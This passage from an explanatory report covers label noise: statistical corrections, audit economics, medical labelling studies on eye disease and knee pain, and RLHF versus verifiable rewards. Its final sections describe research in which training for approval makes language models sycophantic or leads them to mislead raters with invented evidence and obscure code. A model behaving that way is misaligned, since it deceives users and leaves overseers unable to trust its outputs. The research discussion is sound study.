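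The correction is most useful for new data that nobody has measured. Suppose the majority labels 55% of drivers "over" in a second set of videos. If sensitivity and specificity haven't changed, the true share is 50%. But if the new videos show drivers late at night, raters may mistake tiredness for drunkenness, and specificity might fall to 50%. The true share would then be 17%.

A change in the true share alone doesn't cause this problem. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) changed the share of positive examples in the measured sample and then tested the correction on model judges. The correction's average error stayed below 0.7 points, while the paper's own method, which was otherwise more precise, was off by as much as 14 points.

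It's harder to know whether the error rates themselves have changed. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) used an audit of 288 examples to correct the results on 300 others, but the corrected difference between two conditions could still lie anywhere from −14.6 to +19.7 points. The paper notes that a larger audit would narrow that range, but the researchers would still have to assume that the scorer makes mistakes equally often in both sets.

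### Prediction-powered inference

When the audit sample comes at random from the same batch, the company doesn't need the Rogan-Gladen formula. It can simply count the 80 drivers over the limit among the 400 it tested, which gives 20% with a margin of 3.9 points. Prediction-powered inference tries to improve on that by also using the majority labels of the other 9,600 drivers. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, designed it for scientists with a few measurements and many cheap predictions from a model, but majority labels can take the place of the predictions. To estimate an average, with "over" counted as 1 and "under" as 0, the formula is

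estimate = average majority label of the unmeasured examples − average of (majority label − measurement) in the audit sample

Suppose the company's random sample happens to contain too many drivers over the limit. Blood tests show that 23% of the sample are over, but the majority labelled 43% of it "over", along with 40% of the other 9,600. The majority's figure for the sample is 20 points too high, so subtracting 20 from 40 gives an estimate of 20%. Over many random samples, such estimates average out to the true percentage, however bad the majority labels are.

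Bad labels do make the estimate less precise. *PPI++* (2023) points out that the interval can be wider than the one from the measurements alone, and adds a number, λ (lambda), that controls how much the cheap labels count:

estimate = average measurement in the audit sample + λ × (average majority label of the unmeasured examples − average majority label in the audit sample)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the majority labels, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. The best value here is about one third, because 40% of drivers labelled "over" are over the limit, compared with 7% of those labelled "under". So if the share of "over" labels in a sample is 3 percentage points too high, the share of drivers over the limit is probably about 1 point too high. Correcting for this lowers the estimate from 23% to 22%.

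The next table gives the margin of error for the company's 400 tests, and what it would be if the majority's sensitivity and specificity were both 95%.

| Method | Sensitivity 80%, specificity 70% | Both 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Blood tests alone | ±3.9 points | ±3.9 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | ±9.0 | ±2.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±4.9 | ±2.3 |
| The same, with the best λ | ±3.6 | ±2.1 |

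The 9,600 extra majority labels are equivalent to only about 76 more blood tests in the first case, but to more than 900 with the better majority.

These figures follow from formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The paper proves that for large random samples, prediction-powered inference is never less precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction. It also tests the methods on people's votes between pairs of chatbot replies, using a model's verdicts as the labels and a random 10% of the human votes as the measurements. The intervals for how often people preferred one chatbot were 76 to 96 percentage points wide with the Rogan-Gladen correction and 27 to 30 points wide with the best λ. But by the usual formula, the 41 to 49 human votes alone would have given intervals about 24 to 26 points wide, so the model's verdicts seem to have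 added nothing.

### How wrong labels change the ranking of models

Because 28% of its labels are wrong, the company could easily choose the wrong model. A model that repeats the raters' mistakes scores higher on those labels than a perfect model does. Suppose the company uses the majority labels to compare four classifiers, programs that label each driver "over" or "under". The first always matches the blood test. The second is right 90% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to the raters'. The third copies the majority, and the fourth labels everyone "under".

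| Classifier | Score against majority labels | Score against blood tests |
|---|---|---|
| Always matches the blood test | 72% | 100% |
| Right 90% of the time | 67.6% | 90% |
| Copies the majority | 100% | 72% |
| Labels everyone "under" | 60% | 80% |

When scored against majority labels, the worst of the four classifiers ranks first, 28 points ahead of the perfect one. Testing more videos with majority labels would only make the company more confident in this ranking. If it scored the classifiers against its 400 blood tests instead, the perfect one would get 100% and the copy about 72%.

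The damage is often much smaller in practice, because real models don't copy the raters' mistakes so exactly. Guo estimates that 32% of the ImageNet images in a benchmark called ImageNet-Hard have no correct label among the accepted answers. Rescoring models on those images with corrected labels changed the best model's accuracy by only 1 point, and no model in the top ten moved by more than two places.

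### One label for more examples, or several for fewer

A team with a fixed budget for labels can ask several raters about each example or one rater about many more examples. In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove that, if the budget is large enough, one label per example is better for finding out which of two yes/no classifiers is more accurate. They also checked nearly five billion combinations of values and found no clear exception for smaller budgets.

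Suppose raters are right 70% of the time on every example, and the company can buy 3,000 votes. The classifiers are right 80% and 85% of the time, and they and the raters all make independent errors. When the classifiers are scored against the raters' labels, the better one's expected lead is its true lead multiplied by (2q − 1), where q is the accuracy of the labels. With single votes, q is 0.70, so the true lead of 5 points shrinks to 2.0. With majorities of three, q is 0.784 and the lead is 2.8 points, but the company can label only 1,000 examples. The lead is then 1.42 times as large as with single votes, while chance differences are √3, or 1.73, times as large, so the lead is harder to detect. The better classifier scores higher about 98% of the time with single votes and 95% of the time with majorities of three.

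The theorem has several conditions:

- The team draws examples at random, and each vote comes independently from the same population of raters.
- On every example, a randomly chosen rater is more likely to be right than wrong.
- Labels are at least as accurate on examples that only the better classifier gets right as on those that only the worse one gets right.
- Voting doesn't improve labels much more on the first of these two sets than on the second.
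- New examples cost little compared with votes.

Dorner and Hardt also exclude the case where the team needs a classifier's exact accuracy rather than its rank. They still recommend first collecting several labels for a small set of examples to find out whether the instructions are clear.

The second condition rules out shared error. Dorner and Hardt assume that the correct label is the one that a majority of the whole rater population would give, so in their setting that majority can't be wrong. It can be wrong if the target is blood alcohol. A perfect classifier and a classifier that copies the majority differ on exactly the videos where the majority is wrong, and most raters may be wrong about those. Collecting more single votes would then make the copy more likely to score higher than the perfect one.

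The theorem's arithmetic does help the company decide which labels to buy. If raters are right 70% of the time and share no errors, a perfect measurement is worth about six single votes for comparing two classifiers (1/(2 × 0.7 − 1)² ≈ 6). In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, a trusted label cost about 16 times as much as a model's score. If a measurement cost 16 times as much as a vote, the company would do better to buy votes, as long as an audit had found few shared errors.

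### When an audit is worth its cost

An audit is worth paying for if its results could lead the team to make changes worth more than the audit costs. That depends on how much each measurement costs, how much harm a wrong label does, and how likely raters are to make the same mistakes.

Suppose a blood test costs $50 and each wrong label eventually costs the company $200. The audit of 400 drivers costs $20,000, and testing all 10,000 would cost $500,000. Testing a driver is worthwhile if the chance of a wrong label, multiplied by $200, is more than $50. According to the audit, 60% of "over" labels are wrong, so testing one of those drivers prevents an expected loss of $120. Only 7% of "under" labels are wrong, which puts the expected loss at about $13. The company should therefore test the 4,000 drivers labelled "over", which costs $200,000 and prevents $480,000 of expected losses, a gain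 of $280,000.

Before the audit, the company doesn't know that its labels are this bad. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that they are this bad, and that otherwise they are fine, the audit has an expected benefit of $28,000, which is more than its $20,000 cost. If it thinks the chance is 5%, the expected benefit is only $14,000. It could then start with 100 tests for $5,000, which would still measure an error rate of 28% to within 9 points.

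The two kinds of error may also have different costs. If labelling a drunk driver "under" costs $1,000, testing a driver with that label prevents an expected loss of $67, and the company should test everyone.

If measurements are cheap, the team can skip the audit and measure everything. An audit is also poor value if wrong labels do little harm, or if raters can see everything they need and past audits of similar data found few errors. It is worth spending more on an audit when raters lack the information that decides the answer, as when they judge blood alcohol from a video, or when they all learned from the same training or the same model's suggestions. Audits cost more when the target is rare, because they need a larger sample. If only 1% of drivers were over the limit, a random sample of 400 would contain about four of them, far too few to estimate sensitivity.

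A company that can't afford to measure its training data may still be able to measure its test set, which is usually much smaller. Testing the blood of 1,000 drivers would cost $50,000, and the company could then see whether a model trained on the majority labels had learned the raters' mistakes.

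## Training on measured labels: eye disease and knee pain

A team that can measure thousands of examples can train a model on the measurements, not just use them to check its raters. Google researchers moved towards this with photographs of diabetic eyes. In 2017 they had specialists discuss their disagreements instead of only voting, and in 2020 they replaced the specialists' judgement of one condition with a measurement of the eye.

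### Discussion instead of a vote

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage is called diabetic retinopathy, and doctors screen for it by photographing the retina and grading the damage as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. An early sign is a microaneurysm, a bulge in a tiny vessel that looks like a red dot. The dots are easy to overlook, and earlier studies had found kappas of only 0.40 to 0.65 between graders.

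*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compared majority labels with adjudication, in which experts judge independently and then discuss their disagreements until they agree on a label. Three retina specialists graded 1,813 photographs that were clear enough to use. They then reviewed those they had disagreed about, partly in live sessions, and agreed on a grade for each.

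After adjudication, 210 photographs had a grade of moderate or worse. Before the discussion, the majority of the same three specialists had found 185 of these (88.1%), while individual specialists had found between 74.4% and 82.1%. Voting therefore helped, but it missed 25 cases, 22 of which the majority had graded as completely healthy. Across all the photographs, discussion raised 97 grades and lowered only 16. That pattern makes sense if the usual problem is a small sign, such as a red dot, that only one specialist noticed. The other two can outvote that specialist, but the sign is harder to ignore once somebody points to it.

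A majority of the three specialists found slightly more of the cases than the roughly 87% expected if their mistakes had been independent. This is weak evidence that they shared few errors, because they discussed only photographs on which they had disagreed. A case that all three overlooked would normally have stayed "healthy" in the adjudicated labels too.

A later study, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019), gives an idea of how much such cases can matter. It tested a model and local graders on about 25,000 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. A panel of specialists mostly adjudicated photographs on which the model and the grader disagreed, but also checked a random 5% of those on which they agreed. For moderate or worse disease, the panel accepted 96.2% of the agreed answers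 it checked. When the researchers assumed that the unchecked photographs had the same error rate, the model's estimated sensitivity fell from 96.8% to 86.2%, and the graders' from 73.4% to 61.1%.

A few mistakes have such a large effect because most of the eyes are healthy. Suppose a model finds 97 of 100 known cases, and the model and the grader agree that another 870 eyes are healthy. If 13 of those 870 actually have the disease, the model has found 97 of 113 cases, a sensitivity of 86%.

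### Why the majority was wrong

Krause and colleagues also asked three other ophthalmologists to grade the 1,813 photographs. By majority vote, they found 83.8% of the moderate or worse cases, and their majority grade differed from the adjudicated grade on 193 photographs. A retina specialist then looked at each of the 193 and recorded the likely reason for the difference.

| Likely reason | Majority grade too low | Majority grade too high | Total |
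|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a microaneurysm | 63 | 6 | 69 |
| Confusion over a flaw in the image, such as dust | 6 | 33 | 39 |
| Confused a microaneurysm with a hemorrhage (bleeding) | 16 | 14 | 30 |
| Misjudged the extent of the damage | 9 | 17 | 26 |
| Disagreement over whether a mark was a hemorrhage | 15 | 4 | 19 |
| Other | 5 | 5 | 10 |

A speck of dust on a lens can cause a shared error because it can look like a microaneurysm to everyone. But the same speck appears in many photographs from the same camera, which gives a panel a chance to recognise it. Krause and colleagues found that discussion was critical for correcting these mistakes.

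Other disagreements were about the grading scale. The written definitions don't make clear, for example, whether a photograph with numerous hemorrhages is moderate or severe. The specialists had to agree on more precise definitions before they could resolve many of their differences. For swelling at the centre of the retina, some had been counting warning signs within two optic-disc diameters of the centre, while the study's protocol called for one, and looking at the photographs for longer would not have settled that difference.

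An adjudicated label therefore partly reflects conventions that three people agreed on, and another panel might have chosen different ones. Krause and colleagues suggest comparing adjudication panels as a next step.

### How the labels changed the model's apparent progress

Krause and colleagues were improving an earlier Google model that detected retinopathy. They scored each version against both the specialists' majority labels and the adjudicated labels. The table gives the AUC for detecting moderate or worse disease.

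| Labels used for scoring | Earlier model | Earlier model with sharper images | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three specialists | 0.952 | 0.978 | 0.986 |
| Adjudicated | 0.942 | 0.960 | 0.986 |

The total gain was 0.034 with the majority labels and 0.044 with the adjudicated ones. The labels also changed which improvements seemed to matter most. With the majority labels, sharper images added 0.026, and the other changes, including more training data and a newer network design, added 0.008. With the adjudicated labels, sharper images added 0.018 and the other changes 0.026. A team with only the majority labels might have decided that the other changes weren't worth making.

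With the majority labels, sharper images improved detection of mild or worse disease by only about 1%. With the adjudicated labels, they raised the AUC from 0.952 to 0.984. This is probably because mild disease often consists of microaneurysms, which could cover one pixel or less in the original model's images but about seven in the sharper ones. Where most of the specialists had missed the microaneurysms, a model's detection of them was not scored as correct under the majority labels.

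Adjudication takes up a lot of specialists' time, so Krause and colleagues didn't use it for the 1.67 million training photographs, which kept their existing grades. These came from a screening network's graders and Google's own ophthalmologists. The model learned to predict each source's grades separately, so the two sets of grades didn't have to be treated as interchangeable. The specialists adjudicated another 3,737 photographs, equal to 0.22% of the training set, which the researchers used to choose settings such as the image resolution.

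The final model had a sensitivity of 97.1% and a specificity of 92.3% for moderate or worse disease. Krause and colleagues say the small adjudicated set allowed a significant improvement, which is plausible given how the majority labels distorted the comparison above. But they also changed the network, the images and the training data, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the adjudicated grades.

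### Labels from a scanner

In diabetic macular edema, fluid thickens the macula, the central part of the retina. A flat photograph doesn't show thickness directly, so graders look for hard exudates, yellowish deposits left by leaking blood vessels. Discussion couldn't fix these labels, because three specialists can agree about the deposits and still be wrong about the swelling. Krause and colleagues call their use of this substitute a key limitation.

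*Predicting optical coherence tomography-derived diabetic macular edema grades from fundus photographs* (Varadarajan, Bavishi and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence that hard exudates in a photograph are a poor substitute for a scan in detecting macular edema. In one study, only 42% of patients with hard exudates had macular edema on a scan. In another, a third of the eyes with edema on a scan had no hard exudates in the photograph.

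The scans came from optical coherence tomography (OCT), which uses reflected light to produce a cross-section of the retina. Doctors can measure thickness on the cross-section, but scanners cost too much to use in most screening programmes. Varadarajan and colleagues used scans only to make the labels, so that the finished model would need only a photograph:

1. They collected 7,072 photographs of untreated eyes from a retina clinic in Bangkok, where the patients had also had OCT scans.
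2. Two doctors measured the thickness at the centre of each macula on the scan. A thickness of at least 250 micrometres counted as edema.
3. The researchers set aside 1,033 photographs for testing, and made sure that no patient had photographs in both the training set and the test set.
4. They trained a model on the other 6,039 photographs, using the labels from the scans. The model never received a scan.
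5. Three retina specialists judged the test photographs, and the researchers scored both the specialists and the model against the scans.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of flagged eyes that had edema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 85% | 80% | 61% |
| Specialist 1 | 84% | 45% | 37% |
| Specialist 2 | 85% | 45% | 36% |
| Specialist 3 | 82% | 50% | 38% |

The researchers set the model's threshold so that its sensitivity would match the specialists'. Among 1,000 eyes like these, about 728 would have no edema. The model would wrongly flag 146 of them, while a specialist with 45% specificity would wrongly flag 400.

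A model trained on scan measurements could detect swelling in a photograph that specialists can't, because random errors in those measurements mostly cancel out in training. Graders who treat every eye with exudates as swollen make a consistent mistake, which a model trained on their labels learns.

If 42 of 100 photographs with exudates show eyes that really have edema, labels that follow the graders' rule still mark all 100 as positive, so learning other features wouldn't reduce the model's error on them. Labels from scans mark only the 42 as positive, and the model can reduce its error by learning what else distinguishes them from the other 58. Varadarajan and colleagues don't know exactly what their model found, and suggest studying the features that specialists overlook.

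### What the scanner results leave open

The model did worse on photographs from American patients. This second dataset had 990 photographs from a different type of camera, and 7.8% of the eyes had edema, compared with 27.2% in Bangkok. The model's sensitivity was 57% and its specificity was 91%. Graders from the screening network had a sensitivity of 55% and a specificity of 79%, so the model gave fewer false alarms at about the same sensitivity. But it would have missed about 33 of the 77 eyes with edema.

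The drop from 85% to 57% overstates how much worse the model became, because the researchers again set its threshold to match the human graders, who found fewer cases in this dataset. A lower threshold would have found more cases but caused more false alarms. The second dataset also used another brand of scanner, an automatic measurement of average thickness over a wider area, and a cutoff of 300 micrometres. With so many differences, nobody can say which one made the task harder.

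Varadarajan and colleagues compared the model with each specialist separately rather than with their majority vote. Using the majority vote probably wouldn't have changed the result. If the three specialists made independent errors, the vote would have had a sensitivity of about 93%, but its specificity would have stayed at about 45%, because voting can't help when each rater is right only half the time or less. The model's sensitivity was 96% when the researchers lowered its threshold to match the specialists' specificity.

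The majority vote's specificity couldn't have reached the model's 80%, however the specialists' errors were distributed. The majority is right about a healthy eye only if at least two of the three specialists are right. Their specificities add up to 140%, so the majority can be right on at most 70% of the healthy eyes. These figures are approximate because each specialist left out a few photographs as unreadable, but this hardly matters given the size of the gap.

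The Bangkok measurements also depended on human judgement, because the doctors marked the edges of the retina on each scan by hand. A retina specialist with 20 years of experience checked the measurements for a random 5% of the patients. Marking the edges takes much less judgement than guessing thickness from a photograph, because both edges are visible on the scan, but that judgement still matters near the cutoff. If repeated measurements of an eye varied with a standard deviation of 10 micrometres, a reading of 255 would leave about a 31% chance that the true thickness was below 250, under the same assumptions as for the breath tester.

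### Patients' reports of knee pain

No scanner can measure knee pain. Radiologists look at an X-ray to grade the severity of osteoarthritis, which wears down the joint, from 0 to 4. They usually use the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, which dates from 1957. Obermeyer notes in *Algorithms Can Fight Bias* that the original studies were of coal miners in Lancashire and didn't mention their race or sex. In the United States, Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade. Many researchers concluded that the extra pain came from outside the knee, for example from stress, but it could also come from something in the knee that the grade doesn't measure.

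Emma Pierson, Obermeyer and three colleagues tested this second possibility in a 2021 study. They had X-rays from 4,172 American patients who had osteoarthritis of the knee or were at high risk of it. Each knee also had a score from 0 (the worst pain) to 100, based on the patient's answers to a questionnaire about pain during activities such as straightening the knee. Pierson and colleagues trained a neural network to predict this score from the X-rays of 2,877 patients and tested it on the other 1,295.

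They didn't throw away the radiologists' work. The network also had to predict the Kellgren-Lawrence grade and 18 other features that radiologists had scored, such as bony spurs. Training minimised

(pain score − predicted score)² + λ × sum of (feature − predicted feature)²

where λ controls how much the features count. The radiologists' labels steered the network towards medically relevant parts of the image, but the patients' answers determined what counted as a correct prediction of pain.

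Black patients' pain scores were on average 10.6 points worse than other patients' scores. To find out how much of this gap the X-rays could account for, Pierson and colleagues fitted the equation

pain score = constant + b × severity + c × group

in which "group" is 1 for Black patients and 0 for others. The number c is the gap that remains between patients whose X-rays show the same severity. With the radiologists' grade as the measure of severity, the gap was still 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for 9% of it. With the network's prediction as the measure, the gap was 6.1 points, so the prediction accounted for 43%. It also accounted for about twice as much of the gap between income groups as the grade did, and 3.6 times as much of the gap by education.

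The training data needed to include the patients whom the older scale might have overlooked. When Pierson and colleagues removed all Black patients from the training set, the network accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for networks trained on racially mixed sets of the same size.

Jure Leskovec, one of the researchers, concludes that "the pain is in the knee" in *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. Grote and Keeling are more cautious in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (2022), and point out that the study gives no causal explanation. Heavy manual work, for instance, could change how a knee looks on an X-ray and also cause exhaustion that makes the pain worse. The X-ray would then help to predict pain that didn't come entirely from the knee.

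Pierson and colleagues found that the network's predictions remained informative after adjusting for race, income, education, body weight and where the X-ray was taken, so the network hadn't merely learned to infer these factors. But the predictions accounted for only 16% of the variation in pain between patients, compared with 10% for the grade, and left more than half of the racial gap unexplained. The results are good evidence that the standard grade misses something visible on the X-ray, but much weaker evidence about why any particular patient is in pain.

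### Why the patient's answer is the better label here

If the target is pain, a patient's pain score is a better label than the radiologist's grade, even though it isn't a physical measurement and two patients with the same pain may choose different numbers. Pain is a response, and the patient is the one who has it. A radiologist may apply the grading scale perfectly and still grade a painful knee as 1 out of 4, because the scale doesn't record how much the knee hurts. A network trained to copy the grades would reproduce the scale's omissions, however many radiologists voted on each X-ray.

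The patient's answer needs checking for reliability like any other label. Minciullo, Parkes and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing image analysis approaches versus expert readers*, used data from 2,756 people who had answered the same question about frequent knee pain three times over about two weeks. Features that experts had scored on the X-rays predicted the answer from a single occasion with an AUC of 0.63 to 0.67. Among the 1,066 people in the consistent-pain analysis, who gave the same answer each time, the AUC was 0.74. Some of this improvement probably comes from cleaner labels, but some may come from leaving out people whose pain comes and goes, who are likely to be the hardest to classify.

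Minciullo and colleagues also found that a computer's analysis of the X-rays predicted pain no better than the experts' scores did. This is a reason to be careful about Pierson and colleagues' results, but the two studies made different comparisons. The computer in the earlier study used the shape and texture of the bones around set landmarks, while the neural network could use anything in the image. The earlier study also gave the experts an advantage by combining 36 of their scores instead of using one overall grade. Pierson and colleagues report that their network's predictions still helped after they adjusted for 19 features scored by radiologists, which suggests that the network found information about pain that those features missed. Running both methods on the same patients would be a fairer test.

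Developers may still have good reasons to predict the radiologist's grade. Irfan, Khatim and colleagues (2026), in *Knee-xRAI*, describe grading as poorly reproducible between readers, and note that a one-grade difference can change a patient's treatment. Their system measures joint narrowing, bony spurs and bone hardening separately, then combines them into a Kellgren-Lawrence grade. One version reached a weighted kappa of 0.84. A doctor can check each finding that led to the grade, which isn't possible with the network of Pierson and colleagues. But the system still uses the 1957 scale, so its grades may be more consistent without matching patients' pain any better.

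### Pairing a cheap input with a costly label

In both the eye and knee studies, the researchers gave a model an input that is cheap to collect, such as a photograph, and trained it on a label that would be too expensive or impractical to obtain for every future case. The company with the driving videos could likewise train a model on videos labelled with blood test results instead of votes.

Training first requires examples that have both an image and a measured label. Hospitals often have these, because some patients get the expensive test anyway. Varadarajan and colleagues used records that their clinic had already collected. But Obermeyer points out that while every hospital stores X-rays with radiologists' readings, X-rays paired with patients' reports of pain are much harder to obtain.

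People who got the costly test may also be unrepresentative. The Bangkok patients had come to a specialist clinic, so edema was common among them. If 5% of the people in a screening programme had edema, and the model kept its sensitivity of 85% and specificity of 80%, only 18% of the people it flagged would have edema, compared with 61% at the clinic.

The input and the label must describe the same moment, which rules out a long-delayed blood test. The input also must not reveal the result of the measurement. Suppose the police handcuff drivers who fail a breath test, and some of the videos show the handcuffs. The model could score well by detecting the handcuffs and be useless for drivers who haven't been tested yet.

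Varadarajan and colleagues tested which parts of the photographs their model used by training it on circles cut from them. A circle centred on the fovea, the middle of the macula, with a radius equal to the optic disc's width, gave an AUC above 0.85, nearly as high as the whole photograph. Circles centred on the optic disc had to be much larger to pass 0.8. Edema thickens the retina around the fovea, so these results make it less likely that the model relied on something irrelevant, such as a mark at the edge of the image.

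It's best to store the measurement itself, not only whether it passed a cutoff. Varadarajan and colleagues could test their model at cutoffs of 280 and 300 micrometres without remeasuring, and it did as well or better. They could also use the thickness to judge how serious the errors were. Of the eyes with edema that the model missed, 35% measured less than 275 micrometres, fairly close to the cutoff, compared with 17% of those the specialists missed.

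A team with few measurements should use them first for the test set, and then for the examples used to choose the model's settings. Krause and colleagues used their adjudicated grades to choose settings. Training usually needs the most examples, and raters' labels can help there, either as the main labels or as side tasks like those in the knee study. The team should be wary of using raters' labels as the main training labels if its audit has found large shared errors.

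A model trained on measurements may predict them badly, either because it had too few examples or because the input doesn't contain the information. To find out which, the team can train it on a quarter of the data, then half, then all of it, and score each version on the same test set. Varadarajan and colleagues found that performance was still rising when they used all their photographs, so more scans would probably have helped. If the company's model did no better with 8,000 videos than with 2,000, the company should doubt whether a video shows much about blood alcohol.

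A more expensive input doesn't always solve that problem. *Identifying significant structural factors associated with knee pain severity* compared models that assessed knee pain from scored features of X-rays or of MRI scans. MRI shows more of the soft tissue, but the X-ray model did slightly better. A team can compare inputs like this on a few hundred measured examples before paying for the more detailed one.

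## Language models: human approval and checked answers

Like specialists guessing the thickness of a retina from a photograph, raters may be unable to tell from a chatbot's reply whether it is true. But developers also want replies that are clear and pleasant to read, and for those qualities the readers' opinion is the label. They therefore train language models on both human approval and checks such as known answers or program tests.

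### How approval becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on human approval. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps. Suppose a user writes, "Antibiotics will clear up my cold, won't they?" One reply might agree, while another might explain that viruses cause colds and antibiotics don't work on viruses.

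1. Raters compare the two replies. Suppose 60% choose the one that agrees, because it sounds friendlier or because they share the user's belief.
2. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict such choices. It gives every reply a score, and the usual formula for the share of raters who prefer reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B))). A share of 60% corresponds to a difference of 0.41. The developer can then score new replies without asking anyone.
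3. The chatbot writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty discourages large departures from the chatbot's original behaviour.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard result for the third step. If training works perfectly, the new probability of a reply is proportional to

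original probability × e^(β × score)

where β (beta) is larger when the developer optimizes harder. Suppose the chatbot originally agreed with the user about antibiotics 30% of the time.

| β | Chance that the chatbot agrees |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 30% |
| 1 | 39% |
| 5 | 76% |
| 10 | 96% |

The shared error enters in the first step, when most raters prefer the false reply, and the third step amplifies it. The reward model still reflects the 40% of raters who disagreed, but strong optimization produces almost the same result as a unanimous vote would. Hiring more raters wouldn't remove the error. If 60% had preferred the correction, the same training with a β of 10 would have reduced the chance of agreement to under 1%.

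A developer can get a similar effect without step 3 by having the chatbot write several drafts and showing the user the highest-scoring one. With ten drafts, there is a 97% chance that at least one agrees about antibiotics. If agreeing drafts always score higher, the user will then see one of them.

Sycophancy is affirming a user's belief when it conflicts with the facts. Shapira and colleagues prove that light optimization increases it if sycophantic replies score higher on average than corrections. Under heavier optimization, a few extreme scores can matter more than the average. Suppose a model agrees with the user 30% of the time before optimization. Every correction scores 1, while 95% of agreeing replies score 0 and the other 5% score 4, for an average of 0.2. With an optimization strength (β) of 0.1, the chance of agreement falls to 28%. With a β of 2 it rises to 90%, almost entirely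 because of the few replies that scored 4. A team that compared only the average scores would wrongly expect agreement to fall in both cases.

These results describe an ideal version of training, but Shapira and colleagues also found in experiments that gaps in reward between agreement and correction were common and shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration they tried.

### Replacing the reward model with a check

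A verifiable reward changes the first two steps and leaves the third much the same.

| Step | Human approval | Verifiable reward |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Raters compare replies | The developer gathers tasks with known answers or program tests |
| Score | A reward model predicts what raters would prefer | A program compares the answer with the key, or runs the tests |
| Train | High-scoring replies become more likely | Answers that pass become more likely |
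| Where a shared error can enter | The raters' comparisons | The answer key, the tests or the description of the task |

An answer gains nothing here from sounding confident or flattering the reader. People still write the answer keys and tests, so their mistakes can still affect training, but these mistakes are easier to trace. As Shapira and colleagues point out, a check that favours wrong answers has been specified badly, whereas a reward model that favours them may be predicting the raters correctly. A developer can repair a faulty test and run it again on every old answer. To repair the reward model, the developer needs better judgements from people, or a correction based on something other than their preferences. (The next section covers rewards that come from votes among a model's own answers, which have no outside check.)

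### An experiment on approval and correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment on how training for approval affects correctness, using two tasks that had an answer key.

In the reading task, the model chose between two possible answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Three to five people had determined the right answers without a time limit. In the programming task, the model wrote a short program, which counted as correct if it passed every test. Each problem had an average of 34 tests.

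The researchers trained two versions of the reading model, each with a different reward model. One reward model imitated people who had judged similar arguments, and the other had learned from the general preferences of chatbot users. For programming, the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model. Raters in a pilot had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' verdicts, close to the correlation of 0.63 between two raters.

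New raters then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each reading question, with the passage in front of them. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts.

| | Reading, trained on judgements of arguments | Reading, trained on general preferences | Programming |
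|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that raters approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases, though a developer who looked only at approval would have reported progress in each. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a later analysis that cites the experiment, reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points with the general preferences.

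The last row of the table shows false alarms. In the first version of the reading task, the raters' specificity fell from 59% to 35%, and they ended up being right less than half the time, partly because "unsure" counted as disapproval even when the answer was right. A majority vote probably wouldn't have helped with accuracy that low.

The raters seemed to try at least as hard with the trained model as with the original. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions for both models, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. But the trained model supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence, and its wrong programs were harder to read. In one programming problem, the original model's program passed 58.1% of the full tests, and a rater spotted the missing condition in its clear code. The trained model's program passed only 32.6%, but the rater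 approved it because it passed all three tests the rater wrote.

In an appendix, Wen and colleagues trained the models on true correctness instead, rewarding them only for choosing the right answer or writing a program that passed all its tests. For each task, raters judged answers to 160 of the same questions. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading task, the training had not rewarded the model for explaining itself well, and its unconvincing arguments left many raters unsure. Approval of wrong answers increased far less than under the earlier training.

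A team that used human approval to choose between the two kinds of training could therefore have picked the one that made the model less accurate. But the appendix also shows that a check on the final answer leaves out the explanation. Someone who asks a question usually wants an explanation they can follow, and rewarding the right choice doesn't train the model to give one.

### Was the experiment realistic?

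Wen and colleagues say that the misleading behaviour emerged from ordinary training practices. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found good reasons to doubt this.

The training code cut the stories off so early that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model received no story at all, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage. Persuasion was the easiest way to score because the chatbot could seldom find the right answer and gained little from trying. In the programming task, the training code also cut short about a third of the problem descriptions, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

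Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the reading result for the general reward model, in which the score rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. They then supplied the full story, switched to a newer model that could read it, and asked for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they restored the shortened stories but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the score rose. The original result therefore depended on details of the set-up.

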